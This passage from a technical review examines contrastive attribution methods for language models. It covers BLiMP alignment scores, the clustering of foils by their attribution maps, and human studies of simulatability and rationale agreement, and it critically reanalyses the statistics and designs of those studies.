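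GPT-Neo's ordinary gradient × input scores do not favor the last word in this way. They are below chance even when the determiner is next to the noun (0.380, against 0.461 for chance), so contrast had no such bias to correct. Ordinary erasure on GPT-Neo may instead favor the first word. It scores at least 0.94 in the three paradigms where the evidence often opens the sentence, as "Katherine" and "Even" do, but below chance for "A sketch of lights", where the evidence comes second.

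The templates put the evidence in much the same place in every sentence of a paradigm, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) makes a related criticism, that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences that vary little in structure and have implausible meanings.

### Replacing gradients with a split of the logit

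Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test on nine of the 11 paradigms to evaluate ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit difference among the words instead of using gradients. They applied every method contrastively. For GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), averaging each method's nine scores gives 0.74 for ALTI-Logit, 0.63 for erasure, 0.55 for the gradient norm and 0.48 for gradient × input. For GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the averages are 0.70, 0.63, 0.52 and 0.51, respectively. Random scores average 0.51 for both models.

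Other methods sometimes score higher than ALTI-Logit. On the argument-structure sentences, the gradient norm scores 0.751 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.499 for ALTI-Logit. A simpler variant, which skips the step that tracks how information mixes between positions, scores higher than ALTI-Logit in all four determiner paradigms on both models.

Ferrando and colleagues' results for gradient × input cast doubt on Yin and Neubig's findings. In Yin and Neubig's GPT-2 table, contrastive gradient × input beats random scores in all 11 paradigms. In Ferrando and colleagues' scores, it does so in only three of nine paradigms for GPT-2 Small and four of nine for GPT-2 XL. For anaphor number, Yin and Neubig report 0.860, while Ferrando and colleagues report 0.739 for GPT-2 Small and 0.655 for GPT-2 XL.

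Yin and Neubig may not have run the model they describe. They say their GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2 XL, but their contrastive gradient-norm scores differ from those for GPT-2 Small by only 0.012 on average, compared with 0.065 for GPT-2 XL. Their gradient × input scores match neither version, so the model's size would not explain them. One possible cause is a different definition of the input. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and including that vector in the input would change the gradient × input score, which is a dot product, but not the gradient or its norm.

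Ferrando and colleagues also tried longer sentences, including a set that tests subject–verb agreement with one to four "attractors", nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". The average distance to the evidence ranges from 8 to 16.4 tokens. On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit scores 0.57 to 0.64, erasure scores 0.37 to 0.45, and gradient × input scores 0.22 to 0.36, which is close to the random baseline of 0.25 to 0.33.

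The other set consists of sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn in the previous section, where the evidence is the earlier "Evelyn". ALTI-Logit scores a perfect 1.0 on both models. Gradient × input scores 0.111 on GPT-2 Small, less than half the random score of 0.245, so it must usually rank the name near the bottom.

### A larger test on real sentences

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* replaces the templates with about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with one to four attractors. The evidence is the verb's subject, which spaCy identifies. The models are two sizes each of GPT-2, Meta's Llama 3.2, and BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. The models chose the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of the sentences, and the evaluation covers only those predictions. Every method explains the logit difference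 between the correct verb form and the other one.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
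| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

(ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT. Random scores are lower there because BERT reads the whole sentence, about 30 tokens instead of 11.)

ALTI-Logit is clearly best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama, and the researchers could not explain the reversal. The beginning-of-text marker in each Llama prompt may partly explain it. In their example heatmaps, ALTI-Logit gives high scores to both this marker and the subject. If the marker ranks first, the subject can rank second at best, which limits its result to 0.5. But on the smaller Llama, ALTI-Logit ranks the subject among the top two tokens in only 69% of the sentences, compared with 88% for AttnLRP, so the marker can't account for the whole gap.

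The same test measured how much of the total positive score goes to the subject. The highest share for any method on any model is 41%, so even a method that usually ranks the subject first gives most of its positive score to other words.

Another measure counted a token's score as correct if it was positive for the subject and zero or negative for any other token. Random signs get 50%, and nearly every method does worse. The researchers conclude that the measure rests on a bad assumption. That seems right, because words other than the subject can also favour the correct verb form, and a contrastive method should give those words positive scores.

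Neither of these later studies compares contrastive scores with ordinary ones. They help a researcher decide how to compute scores with a foil, but the evidence on whether a foil improves alignment is still Yin and Neubig's tables.

### Is the rule right about the model?

All these scores rest on the assumption that the model relied on the marked word. If a method gives that word a low score, the method may have failed. But the model may also have relied on something else, or the rule may have marked the wrong word, and in either case the low score could be accurate.

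Marking the wrong word as the evidence can change a method's score a great deal. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that, in sentences with several subjects, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject instead of the subject of the verb in question. With the subjects corrected, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small is 0.81 instead of about 0.60. The method and the model are the same, but some of the increase could come from other changes to the data, such as leaving out incorrect predictions.

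A rule can also mark one relevant word and miss another. In "Many people have hidden away", it marks "people", but "Many" shows just as clearly that the verb should be plural. If a model relied mainly on "Many", an accurate map would rank "people" second and score 0.5. Ferrando and colleagues left out the regular and irregular plural paradigms for this reason. A similar problem occurs in "Amanda was respected by some waitresses". The rule marks "respected", because a picture can't respect anyone, but "some" also favours the plural "waitresses" over the singular "picture".

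The NPI paradigm has a more basic fault. "Even these trucks have ever slowed" is ungrammatical because no word before "ever" licenses it. "Only" would license it, as in "Only these trucks have ever slowed", and so would negation, as in "These trucks haven't ever slowed". Token attribution cannot score a missing word. Yin and Neubig mark "even" as the evidence and say that it can appear in the acceptable sentence but not in the unacceptable one, but both sentences begin with "even".

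Blanking out "Even" leaves "these trucks have ever slowed", which is no more grammatical. If a model had learned the rule, its preference for "often" over "ever" should hardly change, so contrastive erasure should give "Even" a low score. On GPT-Neo, contrast lowers the erasure score for this paradigm from 0.960 to 0.556, the largest drop for erasure in either table, and the lower score may be the more accurate result. It is equally doubtful that the gradient methods' gains from contrast are successes. A high score for "Even" would be better justified if it came from a method that compares the word with its likely replacements, as Shilpika and colleagues do, since "Only" is one of them.

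Excluding the NPI paradigm changes the overall results only slightly. For GPT-2, contrast then helps in 6 of 10 paradigms with each gradient method and 8 of 10 with erasure. For GPT-Neo, it helps in 5 with the gradient norm, 2 with gradient × input and 9 with erasure.

Incorrect predictions raise the same difficulty. Yin and Neubig scored GPT-2's correct and incorrect choices separately. When GPT-2 chose the grammatical token, contrast improved all three methods on all three measures, raising MRR by 0.03 to 0.05. The results were mixed when it chose the ungrammatical one. For example, gradient × input rose from 0.55 to 0.64, while erasure stayed at 0.55. A model may get the grammar wrong because it didn't use the marked word, so a high alignment score for an incorrect choice isn't necessarily a good sign.

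A researcher can test whether a model uses a particular word by changing it. If GPT-2 gives "mouse" a higher probability than "mice" after "Phillip was lifting this", and a lower one after "Phillip was lifting these", the determiner affects the choice, regardless of its score on any map. Contrastive erasure ranks that determiner below chance on GPT-2, so the swap would help show whether the model doesn't use the determiner or the method fails to detect its effect. This would test the assumption that the model uses the determiner, but it would not show how much the other words contributed.

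## Comparing many foils to see which words settle which distinctions

The BLiMP test works only where a grammar rule identifies the decisive word in advance. Yin and Neubig also compared one fixed target with thousands of foils and looked for foils with similar score maps. They hypothesised that similar evidence rules out linguistically similar foils. If so, the words that favour "he" over "she" should also favour "he" over "her" and "herself", and grouping the foils by their maps should reveal distinctions such as gender without anyone specifying them first.

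### Grouping foils by their maps

Yin and Neubig introduce the idea in their slides with the prompt "General relativity predicts the existence of", the target "black" (as in black holes), and the foils "red", "yellow", "Asian", "English" and "dog". "Red" and "yellow" form a colour group, and the average of their maps shows which words favoured "black" over other colours.

For the full experiment, Yin and Neubig took the ten most frequent words for each of eight parts of speech in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of these 80 targets had its own random sample of 500 sentences, but all shared the same foils, the 10,000 most frequent items in the vocabulary. Each foil therefore had 500 maps per target, one per sentence, which they joined end to end into a single vector. If the prompts averaged 25 tokens, the vector would have 12,500 entries.

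They then grouped the foils with k-means, which divides vectors into k clusters. The algorithm starts with k trial centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

The table shortens each vector to two entries, one for "relativity" in the prompt above and one for "Douglass" in a prompt that ends "rejected Frederick Douglass's plea for". The scores are invented.

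| Foil for "black" | "relativity" | "Douglass" |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| "yellow" | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| "Asian" | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| "English" | 1.7 | 0.2 |

"Red" is 0.14 away from "yellow" but 0.64 away from "Asian", so with k = 2 the colours form one cluster and the nationalities the other. The centre of the colour cluster is (1.15, 0.65).

For gradient × input, such a centre is itself a contrastive explanation. Averaging the contrastive scores over the foils in a cluster gives

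average of S(t over f) = S_t(i) − average of S_f(i)

which is the score for the target's logit minus the average logit of the cluster. It answers a question about a whole category, such as why the model preferred "black" to colours in general. This doesn't work for the gradient norm.

Yin and Neubig used both gradient methods but only one model, GPT-2 from 2019. They chose it over GPT-Neo because its explanations had matched the BLiMP evidence better. Among explanations that used a foil, though, GPT-2's matched better only with gradient × input.

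### The clusters

Yin and Neubig list 12 clusters, with up to 20 of the most frequent foils in each. For comparison, they list the 20 tokens whose embeddings are closest to that of the cluster's first foil. The table gives a few words from six of these pairs of lists.

| Target | Foils in the cluster | Nearest embeddings to the first foil |
|---|---|---|
| "he" | she, her, herself, hers | her, he, they, we, it |
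| "man" | fruit, mouse, ship, acid, glass | fruits, meat, flower, tomato |
| "page" | tabs, pages, icons, stops, boxes | tab, apps, files, browser |
| "go" | doesn, causes, looks, needs | isn, didn, don, aren |
| "black" | white, red, green, brown | white, Blue, Red, In, The |
| "black" | Asian, Chinese, English, Italian | Asia, Asians, Chinese, African |

The first four clusters fit the hypothesis well. Every foil listed for "he" is a female pronoun, while the nearest neighbours of "she" mix genders and numbers. The foils for "page" are plural nouns and those for "go" are singular verbs, but the neighbours of "tabs" and "doesn" include both singular and plural forms. The foils for "man" are singular nouns for inanimate things, apart from "fish" and perhaps "mouse".

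But the two kinds of list also differ in how widely they sample tokens. A cluster's most frequent members can come from anywhere inside it, while nearest neighbours are the tokens closest to a single word. So the 20 nearest neighbours of "fruit" will be mostly about food even if GPT-2's embeddings also separate singular nouns from plural ones on a larger scale.

In other cases the lists look similar. For the target "for", the cluster and the neighbours of "to" share 11 of 20 entries, mostly prepositions and other short function words. The cluster for "five" is supposed to separate it from words that aren't numbers, but it includes "1" and "2".

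The hypothesis failed in one case, where Yin and Neubig found no clusters that separated singular pronouns from plural ones. They suggest that choosing between a pronoun and a name, or between a male and a female pronoun, often settles grammatical number as well.

### The context words behind each distinction

Yin and Neubig next inspected each cluster's average map to see which words in the prompts scored high. For "he" over female pronouns and names, male names such as "James" and gendered words such as "his" scored high. For "page" over plural nouns, the determiner scored high, such as "a", which can't precede a plural. For "page" over other singular nouns, words related to it in meaning scored high, such as "sheet" and "clicking".

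The model's choice of preposition or adverb depended on the verb it goes with. "Continue" and "lived" favoured "for" over other prepositions, "garnered" and "released" favoured "from", and "dating" and "traced" favoured "back". Words about counting or measuring, such as "age" and "least", favoured numbers over other words.

As in the "barking" example, the words that helped the model choose "girl" depended on the category of the foils. Against male names, they included "Veronica" and "she". Against nouns for people who are older or not female, they included "Meredith" and "young". Against inanimate objects, they included words for people or what people do, such as "delegate" and "invented".

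When the choice was between "he" and a man's name, an earlier mention of that name favoured "he". This result was less obvious than the others, but it makes sense because writers tend to use a pronoun for someone they have just named.

Some of Yin and Neubig's descriptions are loose. They write that adjectives depend on words close to them in meaning, and give "relativity" as a word that favours "black" over other colours. But "relativity" has little to do with the meaning of "black". It probably favours "black" because the next word is likely to be "hole", so the map may show that GPT-2 has learned a common phrase.

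Yin and Neubig also looked at cases where GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, and found that names and pronouns of another gender had often influenced it. An earlier version of their paper adds gender-neutral names as a cause. Both causes are plausible, but neither version gives counts. Many prompts with a correct "he" must also mention a woman, so we would need to know how much more such words contributed when the model was wrong than when it was right.

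### Choosing between French words

Yin and Neubig gave five English–French examples in which a single foil brings out one distinction. The English sentence in one of them is "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today". The translation model had written "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et" and continued with "il", the masculine pronoun. The English "vase" influenced this choice with or without a foil. With the feminine "elle" as the foil, the French words "nouveau vase" also mattered. "Nouveau" is the masculine form of "new", so it shows the gender of the noun. (The noun alone would not, because French also has a feminine "vase", which means mud.)

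The earlier example of "votre" and "ton" works the same way, with the polite "Vous" and "pouvez" as the evidence. In a third example, the model chose "carnet" (a paper notebook) over "ordinateur" (a computer), and the contrast highlighted an earlier "carnet" in the same sentence.

The evidence in all three cases includes words that the model had written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating scores for such words as an answer to a question about the prompt, and calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. "Vous" explains why the model wrote "votre", but not why the translation is polite, since English "you" fits either form. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask why the model chose "Vous" rather than "Tu" as the first word.

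### Would the output vectors alone give the same clusters?

For gradient × input, the target has almost no effect on the clustering. Its score cancels out of the difference between two foils' maps, and k-means depends only on such differences. Unless the software rescales each map first, clustering the contrastive maps gives the same groups as clustering ordinary maps of the foils with no target. The target matters only because it determines which 500 sentences are sampled. The published lists are consistent with this but don't prove it. The clusters for "back" and "five" share 17 of their 20 listed foils, even though one target is an adverb and the other a number.

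The foil's score in turn depends on its output vector, u, which has nothing to do with the sentence. Because a logit is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state, gradient × input becomes

S_f(i) = u_f · v_i

where v_i is the estimated effect of prompt token i on the final hidden state. It is the same for every foil. Subtracting one foil's score from another's gives

S_f1(i) − S_f2(i) = (u_f1 − u_f2) · v_i

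If "she" and "her" have nearly the same output vector, this difference is close to zero for every word in every sentence, so the two foils will end up in the same cluster whether or not the sentences involve gender. The target doesn't cancel out of the gradient norm, but the norm also depends on the foil only through its output vector.

Output vectors form meaningful groups by themselves. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies k-means to a newer model's output vectors, without any text. It finds broad topics such as biology when it uses few clusters, and narrow themes such as bees and honey when it uses many. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorts tokens into 200 clusters and compares each with 100,000 random sets of similar size. In ratings of how concrete a word's meaning is, 60 of the clusters differed clearly from chance.

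The nearest-neighbour lists already test part of this objection, because GPT-2 uses one table of vectors for both embeddings and outputs. The neighbours of "she", which include "he" and "they", are therefore its neighbours among the output vectors too, so the maps may separate gender better than raw distance does. In a model with two tables, the comparison would have to use the output table. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that shared tables resemble the output vectors of comparable two-table models more than those models' embeddings.

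A fairer control would be to run k-means on the 10,000 output vectors themselves, with the same k, and list the most frequent foils in each cluster. The researcher would label the foils beforehand by gender, number and part of speech, then count how often two foils in the same cluster share a label. If foils clustered by output vector shared labels as often as foils clustered by map, the sentences would have added nothing to the grouping.

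It would be worth running this control a second time on adjusted vectors, because a few directions in which the output vectors vary a lot can dominate the distances between them. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) corrects for this with a whitening transform:

g(w) = Σ^(−1/2) u_w

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. After the transform, the vectors vary equally in every direction, so a distinction such as gender can count as much as one that accounts for more of the original variation.

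Another check would use maps that Yin and Neubig have already computed. The sample for "back" covers the same 10,000 foils, but its sentences lead up to an adverb instead of a pronoun. If the female pronouns also form a cluster there, the cluster doesn't depend on sentences where GPT-2 had to choose between "he" and "she".

If the output vectors reproduced every cluster, the clusters would no longer be evidence for the hypothesis, because foils with similar output vectors must have similar maps. The clusters would still describe GPT-2, which presumably learned similar vectors for "she" and "her" because they occur in similar contexts. The average maps would also still be useful, since they show how the prompt's words affect the choice.

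### Checks on the clusters, and later work

Yin and Neubig report neither the value of k nor any measure of how coherent the clusters are. Even at ten clusters per run, 80 targets and two methods would produce 1,600 clusters, and the paper shows 12. These 12 were chosen as examples, so they show that such clusters exist but not how common they are.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) handles this problem better, for clusters of tokens in context. It displays 12 clusters, some of them picked at random, shows 30 random samples from each, and marks whether each sample fits the cluster's theme. In seven clusters, including all the randomly picked ones, more than 90% of the samples fit, and only one cluster fell below 75%.

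The most similar later experiment may be by Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*. They clustered the 67 BLiMP paradigms, rather than foils, by how much each of a model's 144 attention heads helped to judge the sentences. For BERT and RoBERTa, related kinds of grammar often clustered together, though one cluster combined seven NPI paradigms with irregular past participles. To test the clusters, they switched off the heads that mattered most for one paradigm and checked whether accuracy fell further on paradigms in the same cluster than on others. They report that it did.

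Someone could test foil clusters similarly by blanking out the words with the highest average scores in new sentences. If "James" and "his" lead the model to choose "he" over female pronouns, removing them should raise the probability of "she" and "her" relative to "he" more than it raises that of unrelated foils.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the foil clustering on a newer model or in another language. Ferrando and colleagues extended the BLiMP test to small models from two other families, OPT and BLOOM, but did not cluster foils. Tan and colleagues used newer models but generally paired each target with one foil.

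Work on translation has continued to use single contrasts. *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) looks for the English words that lead a translation model to choose one gender over another. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies contrastive explanations to speech translation to find which parts of a recording lead a model to use masculine or feminine forms for the speaker. It replaces the usual difference between two scores with another formula, on the grounds that the difference isn't truly contrastive.

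## Testing whether the scores match or help human judgment

The grammar test used a rule in place of human judgment, and Yin and Neubig interpreted the clusters themselves. Researchers have also tested contrastive explanations on other people in two ways. One is to show people an explanation and see whether it improves their simulation accuracy, the share of the model's outputs they predict correctly. The other is to ask people to mark the words that justify an output and compare these marks, called human rationales, with the model's map.

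The second test measures plausibility. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation plausible if it agrees closely with human rationales, and faithful if it picks out the tokens the model relied on most. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people with a task, such as predicting what the model will do. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

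An explanation can pass either test without being faithful. A program could highlight the words a linguist would pick without examining the model at all. Its maps would be highly plausible, even if the model had ignored all of those words. Another program could colour the first word of the prompt red when the model chose the alphabetically earlier of two tokens, and blue when it chose the later one. Anyone who worked out the code could predict every output without learning which words mattered.

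### Predicting GPT-2's choice

Yin and Neubig recruited ten graduate students in machine learning. For each question, a participant saw a prompt and two possible next tokens, usually with a map of scores for the prompt's words. The participant guessed which token GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted, then said whether the explanation had been useful.

The study used 20 pairs of words. Ten came from BLiMP, such as "herself" and "himself", "cat" and "cats", and "boy" and "dog". The other ten were words that GPT-2 confuses with each other in Wikipedia text. To find them, Yin and Neubig measured how much probability the model gives to word b at the places where the text has word a:

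confusion(a → b) = (1/N) × [sum of p(b | preceding words) over every position where the text has a]

N is the number of sentences. The score for the pair is the smaller of the two directions:

C(a, b) = min( confusion(a → b), confusion(b → a) )

Suppose a text of 1,000 sentences contains "son" 20 times, and GPT-2 gives "brother" an average probability of 10% in those places. The confusion from "son" to "brother" is 20 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.002. If "brother" appears 10 times and GPT-2 gives "son" an average of 30% there, the confusion in the other direction is 0.003. The pair's score is the smaller of the two, 0.002, which excludes pairs that the model confuses in only one direction.

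Yin and Neubig's confusion, which they call a joint probability, is an expected number of confusions per sentence, because they divide by the number of sentences rather than tokens. The measure also favours common words. The chosen pairs range from 0.0106 for "wine" and "grape" to 0.0003 for "summer" and "winter". Pairs like "the" and "a" would almost certainly score higher than most of these, so Yin and Neubig probably applied another filter that they don't describe.

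Each participant got ten word pairs and answered 40 questions in a row about each, for 4,000 answers across all participants. For each block of 40, Yin and Neubig randomly chose one of five conditions: no explanation, or an ordinary or contrastive map from either gradient × input or erasure. They balanced the questions so that each word was the true next word half the time, and GPT-2 was right half the time. Someone who always picked the same word, or always picked the word that fitted best, would score 50%.

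| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

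Participants did worst with no explanation and best with contrastive gradient × input. Yin and Neubig also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in participants' skill and word pairs' difficulty. They estimated the effect of contrast on accuracy at 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050) and concluded that contrastive explanations help people predict the language model's choices more accurately.

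### How much the contrast helped

The gain is very small. The percentages are consistent with 800 answers per condition, so contrastive explanations raised the number of correct answers from 512 to 525 for gradient × input and from 505 to 517 for erasure. That is about one more correct answer per 64 questions.

It is also less certain than the p-value suggests. If we treat every answer as independent and pool the two methods, the difference between contrastive and ordinary maps has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and p is about 0.36. An effect of 1.5 points with p = 0.050 implies a standard error of less than 0.8. A mixed-effects model can shrink the error by accounting for differences between participants and between word pairs, but here those differences would have to explain about four-fifths of the variation in right and wrong answers, which seems unlikely. (Yin and Neubig don't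 say how they coded the five conditions, and that might account for some of the gap.)

The answers also aren't independent, because all 40 in a block share a participant, a word pair and a type of explanation. Each condition had only 20 blocks, so a few easy word pairs in the higher-scoring condition could produce a difference of this size.

Even the evidence that explanations help more than no explanation is weak. The best condition beat the no-explanation condition by 34 answers out of 800, and the same simple calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08.

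Many of the questions may have been unanswerable. Yin and Neubig found that most of the participants' mistakes came from sentences where nothing in the prompt made one word more likely than the other. The three hardest pairs were "son" and "brother", "fast" and "super", and "black" and "green", which are often interchangeable. A map showing which parts of the prompt mattered can't help much with those, so the study may understate how much contrastive explanations help when the prompt contains a clue.

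The design also favours contrast in one respect. Participants had to choose between two tokens, and the contrastive map compares exactly those two, while an ordinary map covers only one of them. So the result shows at most that a contrastive map is better for answering a contrastive question. It doesn't tell us whether people would predict GPT-2 better if they had to come up with the next word themselves, or if they had a different alternative in mind from the one on the screen. (As Besch and Gerstenberg found, people usually have to infer the foil behind a why-question.)

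The signs of the scores could also reveal which token the model chose. Swapping the target and the foil flips every sign in a contrastive map, and English speakers know that "Katherine" favours "herself" over "himself". If the map of the model's choice shows "Katherine" in red, for a positive score, the model probably chose "herself"; if in blue, for a negative score, it probably chose "himself". An ordinary map reveals less because "Katherine" might raise both logits.

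Yin and Neubig knew that explanations can leak the model's output, and they cite earlier advice not to show certain kinds of explanation during the test. They worried less about leaks from maps of scores, because such maps are less able to reveal the output directly. Participants were right about 65% of the time, so they clearly weren't reading the answer off the maps very often. But Yin and Neubig's screenshot of the study includes the message "Correct!", so participants apparently got feedback, and they could have learned what the colours meant over 40 questions in a row about the same two words.

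### Useful explanations and conflicting signs

Contrast had a larger effect on how useful people found the explanations, increasing "useful" ratings by an estimated 6.3 points in the regression. Nearly all of the increase came from erasure, where the share of explanations rated useful rose from 46.50% to 64.88%, compared with a rise from 62.12% to 63.88% for gradient × input. Accuracy rose by about the same amount for both methods, even though perceived usefulness rose much more for erasure.

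Participants were right more often when they called the explanation useful. For contrastive erasure, they got 70.52% right when they found it useful and 53.74% when they didn't. Yin and Neubig take this as a sign that people can recognise useful explanations to some extent. They may be right, but the pattern would also appear if some questions were easier than others, since people who feel sure of their answer are probably more likely to say the explanation helped.

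People mostly want explanations of a model's errors, so it matters whether contrast helps more when the model is right or when it is wrong. Yin and Neubig's two sets of figures are inconsistent on this. In the accuracy table, contrast helps more when GPT-2 was wrong (+2.50 points for gradient × input and +5.00 for erasure) than when it was right (+0.75 and −2.00). In the regression, contrast adds 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right (p = 0.005) and subtracts 1.0 when it was wrong (p = 0.460).

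The regression's baselines, 74.4% for right outputs and 53.0% for wrong ones, suggest that its rows are labeled correctly, even though swapping the two effects would roughly restore the agreement. The signs also conflict for explanations that people found useful, where contrast raises accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points in the table but lowers it by 2.0 in the regression. The discrepancy appears in both the preprint and the conference paper, so neither pattern is safe to rely on.

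### Later studies of prediction

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published another study in which people use next-token contrasts to predict a language model's output. The most similar recent studies test other kinds of explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's written explanation of its original answer. Because they had to apply what they learned to a new question, they could not simply read the answer off the map. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. As with contrastive erasure, people's impression of the explanations improved far more than their predictions.

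Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which one model predicts how another would answer an altered question. The researchers turned attribution scores into words by listing the highest-scoring parts of the input for the predicting model. Of these explanations, the ones that named whole sentences helped most, and rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose added very little.

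It is doubtful that such results carry over to people. In the GPT-4 study, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that a model can make its prediction without using the explanation. Its accuracy would then be a poor measure of what the explanation contributed.

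*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a system that recommends physical exercises. To write a contrastive explanation, GPT-4 received the recommended exercise, a foil that the person might mistakenly prefer, and the features on which the two differed. To write a one-sided explanation, it received only the recommendation. The contrastive explanation is meant to correct the person rather than to show why a model produced a token.

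### Which words people mark

Many researchers recommend contrastive explanations, arguing that people naturally explain things this way. Eberle and colleagues point out that no one had tested whether human rationales are closer to contrastive maps than to ordinary ones. They tested this for text classifiers, using 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations: psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician.

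For each biography, three people marked the words that answered a question such as "Why is the person in the following short bio described as a surgeon?" Three people also marked the words that explained why the person was a surgeon rather than, say, a physician. Eberle and colleagues combined each set of three annotations by majority vote.

People marked four words on average with a foil, compared with eight without one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked words such as "medical degree" only when there was no foil. Lipton's condition would predict this if the foil is "physician", because physicians have medical degrees too.

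Eberle and colleagues measured agreement between the two sets of marks with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the five occupations, agreement between marks made with and without a foil ranged from about 0.40 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. Agreement among people who answered the same question was similar. Adding a foil therefore changed which words people marked no more than asking a different person did. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default.

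Kappa can't reach 1 here, though, because the two groups marked different numbers of words. If people mark eight words in a 50-word biography without a foil, and four of the same eight with one, the two sets agree on 46 of the 50 words, or 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.16 × 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.92, or about 0.79, so kappa is only 0.63, even though the foil added no new words. The reported values are consistent with a foil mostly leading people to drop words they would otherwise have marked. Halving the number of marked words is a substantial change, and it is the change a contrastive question should produce.

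The instructions may have caused some of the drop from eight words to four. Both groups were told to mark all the relevant words, but the group with a foil was also told to avoid any that supported the other occupation and to imagine trying to convince someone. Eberle and colleagues also screened this group with five practice biographies and excluded people whose agreement with the others was low (kappa under 0.5). We can't tell how much of the drop is due to the foil itself.

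### How the models' maps compared

Eberle and colleagues trained RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, to classify the biographies. They computed ordinary and contrastive maps with LRP, gradient × input and the gradient norm, using another label as the foil. For the comparison with people, they used LRP and the middle-sized version of each model.

Contrastive and ordinary maps matched the human marks about equally well. Across all occupations, their agreement scores differed by at most 0.06, whichever question people had answered. Contrastive maps weren't noticeably closer to contrastive human rationales.

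The comparison leaves out much of what a foil might change. To compare scores with marks, Eberle and colleagues kept only the top-scoring words in each map, as many as people had marked in that biography. If people marked four words, a contrastive map that concentrated on four words would look the same as an ordinary map that spread its scores over eight, provided the same four came first. The comparison therefore can't show whether a foil narrows the model's focus, as it did for people. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the top-scoring words discards information.

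They also compared the models' contrastive maps with their ordinary ones, without involving people. The table gives the correlations for the biographies and for a second dataset, in which the models sorted descriptions of animals into eight classes such as birds, fish and insects.

| Model | Biographies (small, medium, large) | Animals (small, medium, large) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
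| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

For RoBERTa, adding a foil hardly changed the ranking of the words. The ranking changed more when the model was less confident in its answer, as when two labels had similar probabilities.

On two sets of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, the maps were practically identical, with a correlation above 0.99 and a kappa of 0.99 for agreement on the top-ranked words. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two labels, a score for one label already takes the other into account.

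With log-probabilities, the implicit foil described in the section on gradients would have this effect. Eberle and colleagues explained logits, which have no implicit foil, but training can create one. When the correct label is t and the other is f, training raises z(t) in proportion to 1 − p(t) and lowers z(f) in proportion to p(f). With two labels, these amounts are equal, so the logits tend to become mirror images. If z(f) = −z(t), then for any method where the contrastive map is the target's map minus the foil's,

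S(t over f) = S_t(i) − S_f(i) = 2 × S_t(i)

The contrastive map is just the ordinary one doubled, with every word in the same place.

### Five labels and fifty thousand tokens

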